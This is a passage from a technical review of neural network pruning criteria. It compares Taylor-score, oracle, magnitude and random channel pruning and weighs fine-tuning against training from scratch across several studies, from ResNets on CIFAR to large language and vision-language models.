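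Random deletion can still do damage that fine-tuning does not repair. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues pruned a ResNet-20 that had 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, keeping either 223 channels (about 70 per cent) or 119 (about 35 per cent) in the layers they pruned. They then either fine-tuned the pruned network or trained one of the same shape from random weights. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

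| Criterion | 223 kept, fine-tuned | 223 kept, from scratch | 119 kept, fine-tuned | 119 kept, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.61% | 89.55% | 89.72% | 88.25% |
| Taylor score | 91.52% | 89.56% | 89.78% | 88.17% |
| Random | 88.22% | 86.28% | 71.49% | 77.90% |
| Weight magnitude | 86.93% | 80.97% | 62.03% | 62.08% |

The Taylor score did as well as the oracle in all four columns, so its errors on single removals had no visible effect on the final accuracy. Both did far better than random deletion, with a lead of 18 points with 119 channels.

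Much of this advantage comes from how many channels each layer keeps rather than which ones. A network trained from scratch inherits only the layer widths. Widths set by the Taylor score still gave about 10 points more than random widths, though the random results varied widely. Pruning by weight magnitude produced such poor widths that the networks reached only 62 per cent with or without inherited weights. For the Taylor score, inheriting the weights added 1.6 to 2 points, a gain that might shrink if the networks trained from scratch were trained for longer.

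### Training the pruned network from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, argued that the weights a pruned network inherits from the large one are usually not useful. They took architectures produced by six methods that prune channels or larger structures, and trained them from random weights. In one version, they used as many passes through the data as for the original large network. In the other, they trained for longer to roughly match the large network's total training computation, up to a limit of twice as many passes on ImageNet.

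Training pruned networks from scratch matched or beat fine-tuning them in most cases. For a ResNet-34 pruned by weight norm, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.56 per cent after fine-tuning, 72.77 after the shorter training from scratch and 73.03 after the longer one. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning is useful mainly for finding good layer widths. VGG networks with widths found by pruning needed only a fifth as many parameters as uniformly narrowed ones to reach the same accuracy. In ResNets and DenseNets, the widths found by pruning often had no advantage, probably because the pruning method removed nearly the same share of every layer.

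*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* did not test the Taylor score. Molchanov and colleagues responded with a VGG-11 that had an ImageNet error of 29.35 per cent after Taylor pruning, compared with 30.00 per cent for a network of similar size trained from scratch. But the 30.00 per cent came from the shorter of two training schedules. The longer one gave an error of 28.82 per cent (71.18 per cent accuracy), which is lower than that of the Taylor-pruned network.

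Training from scratch also requires enough data. There are fewer than 6,000 bird photographs, and a convolutional network trained on them from scratch reached only 10.9 per cent accuracy in earlier work that Molchanov and colleagues cite. The fine-tuned classifier reached 72.2 per cent because it had already learned from ImageNet. The 2016 procedure was built for narrow tasks of this kind, for which the pretrained weights are indispensable.

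Later replies focused on the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Liu and colleagues had mostly fine-tuned with the lowest rate from the original training, for 20 passes through ImageNet. In *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), networks pruned by weight norm and fine-tuned for 90 passes with a decaying rate did better than networks trained from scratch. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, found that Liu and colleagues' claim mostly holds with a small fine-tuning rate and fails with a larger one. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also reports that fine-tuning generally beats training from scratch, by a clear margin on ImageNet.

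These replies support inheriting weights but make the choice of criterion look less important. With a better learning rate, Wang and colleagues brought ResNet-50 to 75.24 per cent accuracy at 2.31 times less computation, pruning by weight norm alone. For the 2019 Taylor score, they list 74.50 per cent at 1.82 times less computation. These results do not isolate the effect of the criterion, because the training also differed. The weight-norm network had 90 passes of fine-tuning, compared with 25 passes for pruning and fine-tuning together for the Taylor network. The Taylor network also started at a learning rate of 0.001, which Wang and colleagues describe as too low.

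### Random layer widths

In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) drew 100 sets of layer widths at random and used a criterion only to decide which channels to keep within each layer. They adjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original layers' outputs, then fine-tuned the five most accurate networks briefly and the best one for 25 passes through ImageNet.

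Six criteria gave almost the same error when ResNet-50 was pruned to 70 per cent of its original computation. The errors ranged from 24.33 per cent for the Euclidean weight norm to 24.77 per cent, and the Taylor score gave 24.69 per cent. Extending fine-tuning from 25 to 100 passes lowered the error of a pruned ResNet-50 by 0.75 points, more than the gap between the best and worst criteria. On the smaller CIFAR data sets, the Taylor score had the highest or second-highest error on three networks.

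"Random pruning" is a misleading name, because the procedure never deletes random channels within a layer. The experiment therefore compares criteria with one another, not with random selection. Its version of the Taylor score is also questionable. Li and colleagues square the sum of weight times gradient over all the weights of a filter. If batch normalisation follows the filter and uses the statistics of the current batch, this sum is almost zero for every filter, as shown earlier, so their Taylor ranking in ResNets may have been mostly noise. This makes the experiment a poor test of the score, but it strengthens the case that adjustment and fine-tuning can make up for a bad choice of channels within layers. The results for FAIR-Pruner also support this, since the large difference in accuracy between its two versions almost vanished after three passes of fine-tuning.

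### Loss before retraining and accuracy after it

The oracle itself has drawn the same criticism. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) asked whether networks with a lower training loss straight after pruning are also more accurate after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models and measured the correlation between this loss and the final accuracy with Kendall's coefficient, which should be strongly negative if a low loss predicts high accuracy.

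A tiny network with ten filters per layer was small enough to test every way of deleting half the filters of one layer. The coefficients were between −0.51 and −0.60. Deleting half the filters of all three convolutional layers gave a coefficient of only −0.14. The tests on larger networks used random combinations, again deleting half of each pruned layer. The coefficients were 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In VGG-19, 71 per cent of the combinations ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss after pruning.

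Feng and colleagues conclude that oracle pruning is invalid for modern networks that undergo retraining. Their samples support a narrower conclusion, because randomly deleting half of every layer usually destroys a network, and small differences in loss between destroyed networks may not be meaningful. In a vision transformer on ImageNet, the losses of ten pruned versions ranged from 6.98 to 7.07. Assigning all 1,000 classes the same probability would give a loss of 6.91, so before retraining every version did worse than uniform guessing. A good criterion is used to find the rare combinations whose removal does little damage, and a random sample of 1,000 is unlikely to contain any.

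They also tested the Taylor score directly on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100. The coefficient with final accuracy was 0.046 for the total Taylor score of the deleted parameters and −0.006 for their total magnitude. Neither coefficient is distinguishable from zero (p = 0.39 and 0.91, respectively), although they interpret the signs as evidence that magnitude behaves as expected and the Taylor score does not.

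Pruning in five rounds of 10 per cent did not improve the prediction either. The correlation coefficients between the loss after each round and the final test loss ranged from −0.12 to 0.10. It is harder to attribute this to destroyed networks, since each round removed much less, though the deletions were still random samples. Retraining briefly before measuring improved the prediction considerably. An engineer with several candidate networks can therefore retrain each one briefly and continue with the best, much as Li and colleagues did with their five.

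### Large models with little or no retraining

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so engineers often do little or none. Feng and colleagues explicitly exclude pruning without retraining from their conclusion. They point to SparseGPT and its 2026 successor ROSE, which prune individual weights using a second-order expansion and, without retraining, give better results than magnitude pruning. Neither uses the first-order score for whole units, so their results support estimating the damage from removal in general, not the Taylor score in particular.

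The driving model that Kim and colleagues pruned without retraining is closer to the case of interest. In its action expert, the Taylor score did much better than a random choice of hidden units, but its advantage over weight magnitude was much smaller.

Even a little retraining may blur such differences. Feng and colleagues reduced TinyLLaVA, a model for images and text, from 3.1 to 2 billion parameters with each of four methods for deleting individual weights, then retrained each version for two passes through the data. The losses before retraining ranged from 1.16 to 1.35, but average scores on five benchmarks afterwards were between 76.28 and 76.75, compared with 77.15 for the full model. The method with the lowest loss before retraining had the lowest average score afterwards, but this order could be due to chance, since each method was run only once and the scores differed by less than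 half a point.
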